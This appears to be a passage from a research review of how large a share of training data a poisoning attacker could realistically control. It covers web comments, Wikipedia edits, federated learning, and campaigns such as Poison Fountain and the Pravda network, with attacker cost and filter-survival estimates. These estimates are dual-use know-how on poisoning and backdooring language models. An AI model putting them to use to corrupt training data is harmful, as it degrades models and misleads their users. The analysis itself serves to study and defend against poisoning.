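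The poisoned share of the text would be much smaller than the share of documents, because the comments averaged only 37.5 words. That is 5% of a 750-word document, so poisoning 1.9% of documents would poison about 0.1% of the words. These figures assume that the attacker reaches every page in the crawl that has comments, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Deduplication made no difference in this test, probably because it compared whole documents and each comment sat on a different page. It would do more against an attacker who publishes the same page on hundreds of sites, since it could remove all but one copy. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims in natural prose. An attacker who wants to lower overall quality would therefore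 need poison that reads like ordinary text.

Sampling weights can raise a small source's share of the training data. Wikipedia is the usual example because developers value its quality. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in the copies that developers download, even if volunteers soon reversed those edits on the site. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They consider edits on this scale unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. The table shows what 6.5% would mean for three training sets if the attacker replaced the whole text of every affected article.

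| Training set | Wikipedia's part | Share within reach |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Over 75% of words | About 4.9% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | 0.10% |
| Dolma 3 | 0.067% of documents | 0.004% |

The same attack could poison more than 3% of BERT's training data, but almost none of a modern collection that consists mostly of crawled pages. Even if the modern collection used each Wikipedia article five times, the poisoned share would rise only to about 0.02%.

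### The case against large fixed shares

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers have greatly overestimated how much an attacker can control in federated learning. There, many phones or companies train a shared model on their own data and send only the updates to a server, which combines them. Published papers on attacks assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of the participants, and those on defences allowed for up to 50%.

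Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At the roughly $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate, that would cost over $6 billion. They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who only tampers with the data on the phones, and 0.01% for one who takes over the phones and writes the model updates directly. The table shows the accuracy they measured at those levels when the server simply averages all updates.

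| Data | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Altered updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the drops given elsewhere in the paper are about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for altered updates.

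Poisoned data does little damage here partly because the server uses only a few participants in each round. If it picks 50 at random and the attacker controls 0.1% of the total, about 95% of rounds include no compromised participant. Altered updates can do more harm than poisoned data with a tenth of the share of participants, because nothing limits the updates' size, much like poison with unbounded gradients. When the server capped the size of each update, every attack at these realistic levels lowered accuracy by 1 point or less.

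But a small share of participants can supply a much larger share of the examples. In the CIFAR-10 test, an ordinary participant had about 50 images, while the attacker could train each compromised participant on 50,000 poisoned images. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the attacker to 100 times the average amount of data, the drops in accuracy on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 became negligible.

The argument applies only partly to web data. Controlling a large fraction of a huge population is expensive in both cases, but one person can publish millions of pages, while each extra phone costs money. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the service already prevents fake accounts. The web as a whole has no such protection, so filters have to keep poisoned pages out of the training set.

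According to figures from Graf and colleagues, a comment that an attacker manages to post has about a 4% chance of surviving extraction and filtering. To affect 1% of a training set of one billion documents, the attacker would need comments to survive on 10 million pages, which means posting about 250 million comments. Most of the text on those pages would still be clean. If the developer doubled the training set with data from other sources, the attacker would have to post twice as many comments to keep the same share.

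### When could the share stay large?

A large poisoned share is realistic for small datasets because the attacker needs fewer examples to reach it. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, which a developer might use to adapt a finished model to a new task, 300 poisoned examples make up 3%. The same share of LAION-400M would take 12 million. Of the ten image datasets in the 2023 survey, only three had more than 3% of their images on expired domains. All three are collections of faces from 2015 or earlier, with at most 2.6 million images.

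The poisoned share could stay fixed as the crawl grows if many publishers acted together. If one website owner in a thousand served corrupted pages to crawlers, and their sites were typical in size, about 0.1% of the crawl would be poison. Crawling ten times as many sites would bring in about ten times as much poison without any participant having to do more. To reach 3%, though, about one owner in 33 would have to take part, and filters would have to miss the poison.

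Writing large amounts of plausible text used to take a lot of work, but language models can now generate it cheaply. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of generating another piece as close to zero, with some commercial models charging under $1 per million input tokens. Even at $5 per million, 100 billion tokens, or 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set, would cost $500,000. Getting the text into the training set is harder. Cheap generation also helps people who fill the web with junk for advertising or fraud, so the amount of junk could well grow as fast as the web does. But ordinary junk isn't designed to damage a model, so its effect is probably closer to random corruption than to an optimised attack.

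Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, found that security companies had blocklisted 10% of all generic domains (those ending in .com, for example) registered in 2025. This shows that harmful publishers can collectively keep pace with a growing web. But the figure is weak evidence about the poisoned share of training data, because a domain can hold one page or a million and most of these domains are used for ordinary crime. Developers can also exclude them with the same kind of blocklist, as the Dolma 3 filters do.

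### Campaigns that target crawlers

Poison Fountain is an open, collective attempt to do this. Its organisers ask people to store and spread corrupted data and help get it into AI training sets. Red Hot Cyber reports that participants think regulation will fail and see sabotage as the only way to stop AI development. According to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026), the group aims to supply crawlers with a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, including code that looks correct but contains subtle errors.

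At about four bytes per token, a terabyte is roughly 250 billion tokens, or 15 times as much text as Halder and colleagues used to train their 774-million-parameter model. But the terabyte is a target for how much poison the group sends out, and developers may keep far less. Crawlers may collect the same material repeatedly, and a developer who recognises the source can block it. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of this data has entered a training set, or of any model performing worse because of it.

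The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. If all those articles entered a training set of one billion documents, they would make up about 0.36% of it. The real share would probably be lower, because the network republishes existing material and deduplication could remove many copies.

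DFRLab's audit *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the Pravda network in Common Crawl and signs that language models had trained on it. Its earlier investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found a rapidly growing number of links to the network on Wikipedia and X. A Wikipedia editor who relies on one of the network's articles may bring its claims into a source that developers value, although linking to the article doesn't itself put it into the training data.

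NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. This is the most cited evidence that the campaign works, but it may have little to do with training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, and NewsGuard's statement in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to "retrieved data". Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a writer who published a false article about journalists who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, which is almost certainly too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on the page.

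This kind of damage is also closer to a targeted attack than to indiscriminate poisoning. Graf and colleagues studied the shift in models' preferences when text favouring one company over a rival made up as little as 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens. Changing a model's preference between two carmakers hardly affects its average loss. Neither the Pravda findings nor the announced aims of Poison Fountain show that anyone has lowered a deployed model's overall accuracy through its training data.

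### Fraction, count or cost?

The most useful measure of the budget depends on what limits the attacker.

| Setting | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker and a very large crawl | Count | Distinct poisoned examples left after filtering |
| A larger random sample of the same crawl | Share | The source and how the developer sampled it |
| Many independent publishers | Share | A separate estimate for each source |
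| Expired domains or other things for sale | Cost | The number of examples at each price, and the date |
| A small fine-tuning set | Share and count | The size of the clean set |
| Federated learning | Share of participants | The limit on each participant's data or update |

The number of poisoned images in an indiscriminate attack, or their price, is useful only alongside the size of the dataset. The 40,000 images that cost $60 are 0.01% of LAION-400M, but they would be 4% of a dataset of one million.

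Targeted attacks and backdoors can depend mainly on the number of poisoned samples. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports on such attacks against CLIP, a type of model that links images with text. At a fixed poison rate, success rose quickly with dataset size once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. However, a commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* points out that the attack described there depends on the poisoned fraction instead.
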